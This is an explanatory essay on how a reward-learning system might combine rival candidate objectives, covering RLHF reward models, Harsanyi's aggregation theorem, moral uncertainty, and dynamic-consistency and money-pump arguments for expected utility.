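# How a reward learner should combine rival objectives, and whether dynamic consistency requires adding them

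## What does it mean for a reward learner to have rival objectives?

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a system infers from human data what it should pursue, instead of being given a goal written by a programmer. Often the data fit several goals equally well, and some disagreements about goals could not be settled by any data. The system still has to act, so it needs a rule for combining the candidate goals. Economists, moral philosophers and computer scientists have proposed adding the candidates up with weights, going by the worst case, multiplying them, holding a vote among them, or treating them as parties to a bargain. There are well-known formal arguments for adding. According to one of them, only an agent that maximises an expected value can keep to its plans over time. That argument was made for an agent with one goal, and whether it extends to a combination of several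 is an open question.

### Rewards, policies and learning from people

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Researchers describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, and for each state and action a probability distribution over the next state. A reward function attaches a number to each step. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a sequence of steps with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return of that sequence is their sum, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

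G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The environment and the policy both involve chance, so the return varies from run to run. The expected return J(π) is the average return over runs, and an optimal policy maximizes J(π).

In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer supplies the reward function, which is hard to do well for any complex task. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that might break a vase or harm a cat while cleaning a room. Reward learning instead learns the reward function from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches someone act and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. People make mistakes, so the system also needs a model of how they choose. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected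 utility). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best option.

Language models mostly learn from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley–Terry model then links each choice to a reward r:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

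Two answers with equal scores have even odds of being preferred. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 3 about 95 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, describes how engineers usually build the model that assigns these scores. They take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and train it until the answers that people chose score above the ones they rejected. A second round of training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores.

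Here, an objective is a reward or utility function that is still a candidate for what the system should pursue. Its credence is the probability or weight the learner gives it, and the credences sum to one. A combination rule uses the objectives and their credences to rank options or policies.

### Why several objectives survive the data

A reward learner may still have several candidate objectives after seeing the data, for four different reasons. There may be a true objective that the learner has not yet identified. The choice between candidates may be a question of value, which no observation can settle. The people who produced the data may want different things. Or one person may hold several values that conflict.

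Failure to identify the objective is the case that computer scientists have studied most closely. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions are consistent with each kind of data. None of the data sources they examined determines the reward function completely, even assuming unlimited data. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, the optimal policies stay the same if the agent gets extra reward for entering a promising state and loses it, suitably discounted, on leaving. Ambiguity becomes a problem when the agent moves to a new environment. For data such as expert demonstrations, Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions can agree exactly in training and yet differ by any amount on the actions whose consequences have changed.

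Human error adds to the uncertainty about the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that the same behaviour fits many pairs of a reward function and a way of planning. Someone who always climbs the stairs may enjoy exercise and plan well, but the behaviour fits equally well with a person who hates exercise and reliably does the opposite of what would serve them. A preference for simple explanations does not rule this out in general. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) start from this result and respond by training on behaviour for which the researchers already know the reward. Their remedy works because a correct answer exists. Credence here is an ordinary probability that better evidence can change.

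Learning more facts does not resolve normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is valuable or right. Ecoffet and Lehman build agents that divide their credence among ethical theories. A lie that saves a life is right under a utilitarian theory, which evaluates acts by total well-being, but may be wrong under a theory built on rules. An agent that knew everything about the lie and its consequences could still face two different reward functions. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore hold the credences fixed, at values that could come from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of the people concerned. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that we are also uncertain whether any reliable method exists for identifying, measuring and aggregating normative reasons.

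A single statistic can hide disagreement between people. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer answer X to answer Y. They may all share one noisy judgement that X is slightly better, in which case the Bradley–Terry gap is about 0.4. Or 60 per cent may firmly want X while 40 per cent firmly want Y. Collecting more labels makes the figure more precise but doesn't distinguish these cases unless someone records which annotator gave each label. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that standard reward modelling assumes the first case and treats conflicting labels as noise around one truth. When the conflict is real, they argue, fitting a reward model is more than estimation, because it merges many people's preferences into one.

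Even one person may not give a reward learner a single objective. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2020 paper by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, which distinguishes instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as separate targets. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object more fundamentally that a scalar reward assumes a person's values share a common measure, when some may not. They suggest utilities with several components, which can leave two options unranked.

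People disagree about whether a person has one true utility function. Several commenters on *What is ambitious value learning?*, a forum essay about learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour, doubt it, because the order in which someone meets two persuasive arguments may shape the values they end up with. One reply is that a person could in principle rank every possible course of action, and that some utility function would fit the best of them. Another commenter answers that the ranking would require many difficult judgement calls, with no independent standard to check them against. If the doubters are right, some of what looks like missing information about a person is a choice that the person has not made.

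### Why the reason matters to the choice of rule

These cases look much alike formally. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) notes that merging several specified reward functions resembles merging the utility functions of different agents. But the credences may represent chances of being true, degrees of moral conviction, shares of the population, or the importance of different values, and the case for a given rule for combining objectives depends on which of these they represent.

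If exactly one objective is true, a compromise has no merit of its own, because a middling score on a false objective has no value. The learner should care about its score on the true objective, and may have reason to wait until it learns which one that is. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses an agent that has a fixed probability, at each step, of learning the true reward function. Its best policy balances reward on the average of the candidates against the ability to pursue whichever candidate turns out to be true. As the expected time until the agent learns the true function grows without limit, maximising the average becomes optimal.

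When rival objectives belong to different people, combining them raises a problem of fairness. Each person lives with the outcome, so a zero on the minority's objective is a loss that someone bears. If the objectives are instead hypotheses about a single unknown objective, a zero on one of them is a loss only if that hypothesis is true. A rule that protects the worst-off objective therefore has an obvious appeal for different people's objectives that it lacks for rival hypotheses.

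Moral theories are harder to classify. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes William MacAskill's proposal to treat them like empirical hypotheses. Each theory assigns every action a degree of choiceworthiness, and the agent maximises expected choiceworthiness, using its credences in the theories as probabilities. The paper objects that a theory with very little credence can then determine the decision if its evaluations are extreme enough. The proposal is easiest to accept for someone who thinks that one theory is true, and anyone who doubts that there is a moral truth needs a different reason to average the theories' evaluations.

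A formula may be the wrong way to resolve conflicts between one person's values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that when honesty and tact conflict, a more comprehensive value, such as respect for the person one is talking to, could explain when each should come first. A learner that had settled on fixed weights, such as 60 per cent honesty and 40 per cent tact, would never look for this more comprehensive value.

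### What a utility number means

Every rule that adds or compares scores relies on the scores meaning something. Decision theorists get that meaning from choices between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries;
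- transitivity: an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z;
- continuity: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y;
- independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

Any such agent has a VNM utility, which is a function on outcomes, and always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

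Suppose an agent's utilities for three outcomes are 10, 5 and 0. The 5 means that the agent is indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and a fair coin toss between the other two. Utilities of 110, 60 and 10 express the same preferences, since 60 is again halfway. Multiplying a VNM utility by a positive number or adding a constant never changes the preferences it represents, so its unit and zero are conventions, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. The same is true of rewards. Skalse and colleagues show that even complete knowledge of someone's preferences over lotteries of trajectories does not determine the reward's unit. This is harmless with one objective, but with two, a score of 10 on one and 8 on the other cannot be added until something fixes a common scale, which may not exist for theories as different as utilitarianism and rule-based ethics.

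### When averaging the rewards is exactly right

Assume for now that the scale is common, the credences are fixed, and one of the objectives is true. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the expectation covers both chance in the surroundings and uncertainty about the objective. It could compute each policy's expected return under every objective, weight the results by credence and add. There is a shortcut: average the reward functions themselves, once, and hand the result to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that the two procedures agree, adapting a result that Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007. With credences pᵢ, objectives Rᵢ and states Sₜ,

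Σᵢ pᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(Sₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ(Sₜ)]

The credence-weighted expected return equals the expected return under the single reward function R̄ = Σᵢ pᵢRᵢ. This follows from swapping the order of two averages, one over objectives and one over trajectories, which is valid as long as returns are bounded. For example, if a policy earns 4 and then 6 under R1 and nothing under R2, with credences 0.6 and 0.4 and no discounting, its expected returns are 10 and 0, and their weighted average is 6. The averaged reward is 2.4 at the first step and 3.6 at the second, which also adds up to 6.

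Because the equation holds for every policy, both problems have the same optimal policies, so an uncertain learner can run on software built for a learner with no uncertainty. Some other rules do not reduce to a single reward in this way. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that lexicographic priority, which maximises one objective first and uses the next only to break ties, has no equivalent single reward function except in degenerate cases.

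The averaging identity holds only if all the objectives share one discount factor and the credences stay constant while the agent acts, which fails if the agent's own behaviour can shift them. It also assumes, without showing, that a learner should maximise expected return. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) starts instead from a probabilistic model in which the chance that an answer is optimal grows exponentially with its reward. In that model, the single score that replaces an uncertain reward is higher than the reward's mean.

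### The same scores under different rules

For example, a learner might have two objectives left, R1 with credence 0.6 and R2 with credence 0.4, both measured on the same scale. It must pick one of three options outright.

| Option | Score on R1 | Score on R2 | Weighted sum | Lowest score | Geometric rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | **6** | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** | **5** |

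The weighted sum multiplies each objective's score by a weight, here the learner's credence in that objective, and adds the results. This rule selects A. A learner that follows only the likeliest objective also takes A, but the two rules can choose differently. If A scored 8 on R1 instead of 10, its weighted sum would drop to 4.8 and the first rule would select C. The second rule would still select A, because A would still be the best option on R1.

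The maximin rule picks C, the option whose lowest expected score on any objective is highest. It does not use credences, so C would win even if R1 were 99 per cent likely. The geometric rule raises each expected score to the power of the credence in that objective and multiplies the results. With zero as the baseline, a zero on either objective makes the product zero, and C wins again with 5^0.6 × 5^0.4 = 5.

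So the rules disagree on identical information, and learning R1 and R2 more carefully would not resolve the disagreement. If the two objectives are hypotheses about one true goal, A is worth a point more than C on average, and C's evenness does not matter. But if they describe what 60 people and 40 people want, A leaves the 40 with nothing, while C gives all hundred a score of five.

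## Why would a weighted sum be the right way to combine objectives?

The best-known argument for adding objectives comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that, under a few conditions, a society's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The proof doesn't depend on the members being people, so a reward learner's candidate objectives can take their place. If the conditions hold for the learner, they rule out both the maximin rule and the geometric rule.

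### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose there are n objectives, and each ranks lotteries in a way that satisfies the four VNM axioms. Each then has a VNM utility, v₁ to vₙ. The combination also ranks all the lotteries and satisfies the axioms, so it has a VNM utility v of its own. Only one condition links the combination to the objectives. This is Pareto indifference: if two lotteries are equally good on every objective, they are equally good on the combination. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state the result, there are then numbers a₁ to aₙ and b such that, for every lottery,

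v = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b

The constant b has no effect on choices. The weights can be zero or negative, because Pareto indifference covers only ties. A combination that ranked all options in the reverse order of R1 would satisfy Pareto indifference. Strong Pareto excludes such cases by also requiring the combination to rank one lottery above another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Under strong Pareto, the weights can always be chosen so that all are positive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, note that Harsanyi used Pareto indifference in 1955 and suggested strong Pareto in a footnote.

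*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum essay on how an AI might serve all of humanity, derives Pareto indifference from ex ante Pareto. Pareto indifference may otherwise look like the more doubtful assumption, since a combination could have mild preferences of its own between options that tie on every objective. Suppose lotteries X and Y tie on every objective, and C is better than D on every objective. If we mix a small chance of C into X and the same chance of D into Y, the first mixture is better on every objective, so the combination must prefer it. This holds however small the chance is, so by continuity the combination cannot prefer Y to X. Swapping X and Y in the argument shows that it cannot prefer X to Y either.

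The weights are unique only if no objective equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the others. Fleurbaey and Mongin give a case where the third objective, v₃, equals 2v₁ + 2v₂. A combination that ranks by 2v₁ + 2v₂ can also be written as 4v₁ + 4v₂ − v₃, which gives v₃ a negative weight even though the combination ranks options exactly as v₃ does. A learner's candidate objectives may well be related in this way, and then the sign and size of any one weight mean little.

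### Why the theorem holds

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use lotteries over fruit to prove the theorem for two people, and the same idea works on the running example. We add an option Z that scores zero on both objectives and set the combination's utility for Z to zero.

1. Take a lottery that yields C or Z with equal chances. Its expected score is 2.5 on each objective.
2. Build a second lottery with the same expected scores out of A, B and Z. A chance of 0.25 of A contributes 2.5 on R1, a chance of 0.3125 of B contributes 2.5 on R2, and Z takes up the rest.
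3. The two lotteries tie on both objectives, so by Pareto indifference they tie on the combination.
4. The combination has a VNM utility, so a tie means equal expected utility: 0.5v(C) = 0.25v(A) + 0.3125v(B).
5. Double both sides, and write w₁ for v(A)/10 and w₂ for v(B)/8. The result is v(C) = 5w₁ + 5w₂.

So the combined utility of C is its score on R1 times one weight plus its score on R2 times another. The weights depend only on A and B, so they stay the same when any other outcome replaces C.

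The general proof has the same structure. Pareto indifference implies that the combined utility of a lottery depends only on its list of expected scores. The VNM axioms imply that mixing two lotteries averages their combined utilities, just as it averages their scores. A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant. *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem* proves the result with a geometric argument about separating planes, and notes that Harsanyi's own proof relied on implicit assumptions the theorem does not need.

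Any rule that does not add must break one of the conditions. Under the maximin rule A and B tie, since each has a lowest score of zero. Independence then requires that a coin toss between them be no better than either, but the maximin rule prefers the toss because its expected scores are 5 and 4. The rule can be made to satisfy independence by finding the lowest score in each outcome first and averaging afterwards. The toss is then worth zero, because it always leaves one objective with nothing. However, the changed rule prefers a sure outcome that scores 1 on both objectives to the toss, even though the toss has a higher expected score on each, and this violates ex ante Pareto. The essay on CEV raises the same objection to adding a separate term for equality, because an AI built that way could choose something that everybody expects to be worse.

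Most of the disagreement is about independence. A commenter on that essay describes two agents: one wants at least 90 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips, and the other wants staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. An AI that gives everything to either one leaves the other worse off than fighting would, so the only merger both could accept is a lottery. An AI that satisfies the VNM axioms can be indifferent between the lottery and its two outcomes, but it cannot prefer the lottery to both. This is a serious objection when the objectives belong to parties who must agree, but rival hypotheses about one goal require no such agreement. For rival hypotheses, the usual defence of independence is that an agent that violates it cannot keep to its plans.

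### The version for policies

Harsanyi assumed that the combination satisfies the VNM axioms. Stuart Armstrong's forum post *If you don't know the name of the game* gives an argument without this assumption, for two people bargaining. Nisan's *A fungibility theorem* (2013) restates the result for a single agent with several values.

The argument needs a set of policies that the agent can mix at random. If it can follow policy π or policy ρ, it can also toss a weighted coin and follow whichever comes up. Each policy has an expected score on every objective, and a mixture's scores lie on the straight line between the scores of the policies it mixes. The available scores therefore form a convex set, one that contains the whole line between any two of its points. For A, B and C the set is a triangle:

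```
R2
8 |B
7 |     . *
6 |          .  *
5 |               .    C
4 |                    .   *
3 |                         .  *
2 |                              . *
1 |                                   .*
0 +----------------------------------------A
   0                   5                   10  R1
```

In the drawing, the dots are mixtures of A and B. The stars are mixtures that include C, and they lie further out. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy is better on one objective without being worse on another. The Pareto-optimal points in the drawing are A, B, C and the two starred edges. The theorem is that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the objectives, with non-negative weights that are not all zero.

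To see why, pick a Pareto-optimal point. No available point lies above and to the right of it. Because the set is convex, a straight line through the point can separate the set from all the points that would be better on both objectives. The slope of that line gives the weights. For the edge from C to A, the slope is −1, so R1 and R2 get equal weight, and A and C both have a weighted sum of 5. For the edge from B to C, the weights are 0.375 and 0.625.

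| Weight on R1 (the rest goes to R2) | Option with the highest weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | B |
| Between 0.375 and 0.5 | C |
| Above 0.5 | A |

All three options are Pareto optimal, so the theorem does not favor the weighted sum, which picks A, over the maximin rule, which picks C. It rules out only policies that could improve on one objective without doing worse on the other, such as a coin toss between A and B, which scores 5 and 4 when C scores 5 and 5. A learner that picks C acts as if R1 had a weight between 0.375 and 0.5, whatever its credence in R1.

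Neither theorem involves credences or determines the weights. Armstrong acknowledged at the end of his post that two people who agree to maximise a weighted sum still have to bargain over the weight. *Gains from trade*, another forum essay, describes a research project in which adding seemed evidently correct but "all ways of weighting had their problems". If exactly one objective is true and all share a scale, the credences are the natural weights because they are probabilities. Pareto optimality alone does not favour them over, say, 0.9 and 0.1.

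The theorem also depends on what counts as an objective. A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* imagines someone who needs both food and water and can have either 1,000 units of one or 100 units of each. The person would live for a day with the large supply of one resource and about a hundred days with the balanced supply, but an equally weighted sum of food and water favours the 1,000 units. Tossing a coin between the two large supplies gives a higher expected amount of both, 500 units of each, so the balanced supply is not Pareto optimal even though it is the sensible choice. Other commenters replied that food and water are means to survival, and that survival should be the objective. That reply is right, but it shows that the Pareto condition suits complete objectives better than components of one. Each hypothesis about a person's whole reward function already includes how food and water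 work together. Separate scores for honesty and tact may leave out how the two interact, in which case a policy with a higher expected score on both can still be worse.

### Are the weights an input or a result?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on decision theory, raised a different objection in the comments. An agent's decision rule has to work for many sets of options, and a rule might choose a Pareto-optimal option from every set even though a weighted sum would need different weights for each set to match those choices. No single weighted sum would then reproduce the rule. Dai was thinking of bargaining rules. The geometric rule, which is closely related to the one John Nash proposed for bargaining, illustrates the problem.

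Suppose A scores 10 on R1 and 0 on R2, B scores 0 and 8, and the learner has credence 0.6 in R1 and 0.4 in R2. If it can also choose mixtures of A and B, a learner using the geometric rule chooses A with probability 0.6, for expected scores of 6 on R1 and 3.2 on R2. A learner maximizing a weighted sum could choose that mixture only if A and B had equal sums, which requires weights on R1 and R2 in the ratio 4 to 5. If B's score on R2 rises from 8 to 20, the geometric rule gives the same mixture, with expected scores of 6 and 8, but the weights must now be in the ratio 2 to 1.

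Nisan replied that an agent should consider all the menus it might face, and their probabilities, and commit to one policy for all of them. Suppose the two menus above are equally likely. Using the geometric rule on each gives average scores of 6 and 5.6. If the learner instead always took A from the first menu, and took A with probability 0.25 from the second, its averages would be 6.25 and 7.5, which is better on both objectives. This plan maximises 2R1 + R2 on both menus. The geometric rule compromises within each menu, so it misses the chance to favour R1 where that lowers R2 only a little, and R2 where R2 can rise most.

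Armstrong's original example works the same way. Two people can split a few euros, or one of them can have an aircraft carrier while the other gets nothing. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, a standard bargaining rule, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so whoever has the option of the carrier gets it half the time. If neither knows beforehand who will have the option, each gets a quarter of a carrier on average, plus some chance of a few euros. If they instead agree that whoever has the option always takes the carrier, each gets half a carrier on average.

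Wei Dai accepted that committing in advance avoids this kind of loss, but he did not think this showed that an agent should add its objectives. The agent could apply its bargaining rule once, to the full set of plans, and carry out the result. Some weighted sum would also recommend that plan, but finding its weights would require solving the bargaining problem first, which would already settle the decision. Nisan agreed that an agent whose policy happens to maximise a weighted sum need not decide by computing one. I think Wei Dai is right about procedure, but the theorem still constrains behaviour, because a learner that compromises afresh on every menu, with no fixed weights behind its choices, can end up with less on every objective.

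His other objection concerns beliefs. Expected scores depend on probabilities, so the convex set changes shape as evidence comes in. A policy that is better on every objective by today's beliefs may not have looked better yesterday, and Nisan conceded in a note added to the post that it is unclear which beliefs to use. One answer in the comments is to fix the weights at the outset and then update only the probabilities. Perplexed, a commenter on Armstrong's post, asked why anyone should keep to such a deal, since new information may leave one party with no reason to cooperate beyond a promise made in ignorance. This objection is weaker for a single learner with several hypotheses, which has no parties who could leave. Fixed weights also require one shared set of beliefs, as *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* makes explicit. *Toward negotiable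 reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that when the parties' beliefs differ, a Pareto-optimal policy shifts weight over time towards those whose beliefs predicted events better.

### Does the sum add up amounts of good?

The economist Amartya Sen wrote in 1977 that Harsanyi's theorem delivers "only linearity", not the justification for utilitarianism that Harsanyi thought he had found. A VNM utility represents which gambles someone would accept, and it may not measure the amount of good in an outcome. Suppose a person's well-being would be 0, 3 or 10 in three outcomes, and the person is cautious enough to be indifferent between the middle outcome for sure and a fair coin toss between the other two. If the worst outcome is assigned a VNM utility of 0 and the best 10, the middle outcome has a utility of 5. Adding that 5 to other people's utilities counts the person's caution as if it were well-being.

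The economist John Weymark sharpened the point in 1991. The VNM axioms concern only which lottery is preferred to which, and expected utility is a convenient way of writing those preferences down. If each utility v is replaced by eᵛ, for instance, every ranking stays the same, but a combination that was a sum becomes a product. The fact that the formula is a sum therefore has no meaning apart from the scale. This does not justify the geometric rule, which multiplies the expected VNM scores themselves and so produces a different ranking.

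Fleurbaey and Mongin answer by starting with a utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total well-being and has no view yet about risk. They assume that she can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of people's VNM utilities must then rank outcomes the same way as total well-being. If everyone's well-being can vary continuously and independently, the two sums can give the same ranking only if each person's VNM utility is their well-being, up to a choice of zero and unit. Anyone else who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then also maximise a weighted sum of well-being, though perhaps with unequal weights. If the population includes the cautious person, this utilitarian would have to give up either the VNM axioms or Pareto indifference. The disagreement is then about Harsanyi's premises, as I think it should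 be.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves doubts that there was ever a separate quantity that VNM utility fails to measure. She argues that before decision theory, the meanings of words like "well-being" did not determine whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. Harsanyi proposed a way to make these words precise, and she thinks the remaining disagreement is about what a word means.

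Learned rewards have a more basic problem, because their scores may not be VNM utilities. A Bradley–Terry score gap reflects only how reliably people choose one definite answer over another. Suppose 95 per cent of annotators prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, while only 73 per cent notice that a piece of medical advice is wrong. The score gaps are about 3 and 1. A training algorithm that maximises expected score would then accept the medical error to avoid the spelling mistake, although no annotator expressed a preference about that trade. Harsanyi's theorem applies to reward models only if their expected scores match people's preferences between risky prospects. Comparisons of definite answers do not test this, but data on choices between gambles would help. Even with such data, Sen's question would still matter to a designer who wants the system to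 promote people's well-being, but much less to one who wants it to act on their preferences.

### Moral theories in place of people

*Uncertain Values* (Riedener, 2021) applies Harsanyi's kind of argument to an agent that is unsure which theory of value is true. In one example, Raphael has a single pill that can relieve either Martha's mild headache or the much greater pain of a donkey called Baldwin. One theory puts human interests first and favours Martha, while another gives equal weight to animals and favours Baldwin. Riedener asks which option is better given Raphael's uncertainty, and calls this kind of goodness m-value to distinguish it from value according to the true theory.

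The theories now take the place of Harsanyi's citizens. Two options have equal m-value if every theory that Raphael takes seriously rates them equally. One option has more m-value than another if it is at least as good on all of those theories and better on some. If each theory's ranking and the m-value ranking also satisfy the VNM axioms, m-value is a weighted sum of the theories' values. Riedener defends the view that the weights represent the theories' probabilities, which makes the sum an expected value.

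The Pareto condition is easier to accept for theories than for people. Greaves reports an objection by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that society should defer to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs, so unanimous support for a gamble may carry little weight if it rests on mistaken beliefs. This problem does not arise for Raphael, because he evaluates every theory using his own factual beliefs. He also does not owe the theories a fair chance of winning. The VNM axioms are harder to accept, because a theory that gives one value absolute priority over another violates continuity, and a theory on which some goods cannot be compared violates completeness. Riedener restricts his main argument to theories about the value of outcomes and treats incomparable values separately.

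Even where the axioms hold, the theorem does not separate a theory's probability from the size of its unit. Suppose Raphael's m-value ranking gives the two theories weights of 0.6 and 0.4. He might have credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and measure both theories in the same unit, or he might have a credence of 0.5 in each and count a unit of value on the first theory as worth one and a half units on the second. He would make the same choices either way. Riedener therefore needs further arguments to explain what it means to compare amounts of value across theories and to assign a theory a probability.

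## Does staying consistent over time require expected utility?

The planning defence of independence relies on dynamic consistency. An agent is dynamically consistent if it still prefers the option it planned to choose when the time comes, provided nothing unforeseen has happened. According to the defence, an agent that violates independence will make plans it later wants to abandon, and may pay for things it could have had for free. The argument concerns one agent with one ranking of lotteries.

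### A plan that falls apart

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million because they don't want to risk getting nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Both of these lotteries might pay nothing, so the bigger prize matters more to them.

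Each preference seems reasonable, but together they violate independence. A one-in-three chance of $3 million is the same as a two-in-three chance of a coin toss for $3 million. So the second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each, yet the preference reverses.

A decision tree represents a choice made in stages. At a decision node the agent picks a branch, and at a chance node each branch occurs with a known probability. Every path ends in an outcome.

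```
          1/3
        +------ nothing
chance -|
        | 2/3              +-- $1 million for certain
        +------ decision --|
                           +-- coin toss: $3 million or nothing
```

A plan specifies a choice at every decision node the agent might reach, so each plan amounts to a lottery. At the start, the plan to take the coin toss gives a one-in-three chance of $3 million, and the plan to take the sure million gives a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The agent prefers the coin-toss plan. But if it reaches the decision node, it prefers the sure million to the coin toss. It hasn't learned anything surprising, because it always knew it would get to choose only if it reached that node. An agent can also abandon its plan because its objectives discount the future at different rates, but timing plays no part here.

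### Hammond's derivation

The economist Peter Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, does not assume that an agent has a ranking at all. He starts with three conditions on behaviour and derives the ranking from them:

- unrestricted domain: the agent has at least one acceptable move at every decision node of every finite tree;
- consistency in subtrees: the agent behaves the same way at a node whether the node sits inside a larger tree or the tree begins there;
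- consequentialism: if two trees make the same lotteries available, the agent's behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both, whatever the shape of the trees.

These conditions rule out cycles. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X when it chooses between two at a time. Offered all three at once, it has to choose one, say X. Now suppose that it must first either take Y or move on to a choice between X and Z. The same three lotteries are available, so consequentialism requires it to end up with X. But at the later node only X and Z remain, and consistency requires it to take Z. The same kind of contradiction follows if it chooses Y or Z when offered all three. With a similar argument for ties, Hammond shows that the agent's behaviour in every tree maximises a complete and transitive ranking.

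Independence follows from a tree like the one in the drawing. With probability p, the agent reaches a choice between X and Y, and otherwise it gets Z. If it prefers X to Y, consistency requires it to take X at that node. By consequentialism, the whole tree is equivalent to a single choice between a mixture of X with Z and a mixture of Y with Z, so the agent must prefer the mixture containing X. The person with the million-dollar preferences cannot meet both conditions, because consistency requires them to take the certain million at the node, while consequentialism requires them to end up with a one-in-three chance of $3 million.

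The three conditions do not quite imply expected utility. Hammond's example is an agent that maximises the probability of the best outcome and considers the second-best only to break ties. It satisfies all three conditions, but no utility function represents its ranking. To exclude such agents, he adds a continuity condition: if a move stays acceptable as the probabilities in a tree approach certain limits, it is also acceptable at those limits. An agent that satisfies all four conditions maximises the expected value of a VNM utility.

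The need to keep to plans gives little support to the continuity condition. Gustafsson considers someone who would refuse even the smallest risk of death to get two candy bars instead of one. This person would pay a fixed sum to remove even the tiniest risk of death, so an exploiter could collect the money with almost no chance of having to provide anything in return. Gustafsson calls this almost a money-pump argument, and he acknowledges that some rankings that violate continuity never lead to a sure loss. An agent that gives one goal absolute priority over another can therefore keep to its plans.

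Hammond considers consistency in subtrees "almost tautological", because an agent that has reached a node can only choose from what remains of the tree. His later version of the argument, *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), separates plans from actual behaviour. An agent may revise its plans as often as it likes, he argues, but only its moves have consequences. The question is then whether those moves lead to results it could have predicted it would regret.

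Hammond borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio for $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. He then realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. Hammond proves that an agent can avoid such mistakes in every finite decision tree only if its preferences between pairs of options are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a version of the sure-thing principle, which extends independence to events with unknown probabilities. Under this principle, if two prospects differ only when some event occurs, the agent must rank them as it would if it knew that the event had occurred.

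### Where the money goes

An agent that changes its mind is not necessarily worse off. To show that an agent is worse off, Gustafsson uses a money pump, a series of offers that leads the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew all the offers in advance.

In a simpler scheme, the agent pays a fee for every trade. Suppose it owns a ticket that pays $1 million if an event with a two-in-three chance occurs.

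1. Before the event, the agent pays $100 to swap this ticket for one that gives it a coin toss for $3 million if the event occurs.
2. The event occurs, and the agent pays another $100 to swap the coin toss for $1 million.

The agent now has what the original ticket would have paid, minus $200. If the event had not occurred, it would have lost the first $100 and received nothing. But this scheme works only on an agent that does not look ahead, because one that foresaw the second swap would have no reason to make the first.

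Gustafsson's pump works on agents that do look ahead. This time the agent starts with the coin-toss ticket, and it knows that if the event occurs, a trader will offer it $1 million in exchange for the toss. Before the event, the trader offers to cancel that later offer for $100, payable whatever happens. The agent reasons backwards from the last choice and sees that it would accept the million, so refusing to pay now would leave it with a two-in-three chance of $1 million. It prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million, even after paying $100, so it pays.

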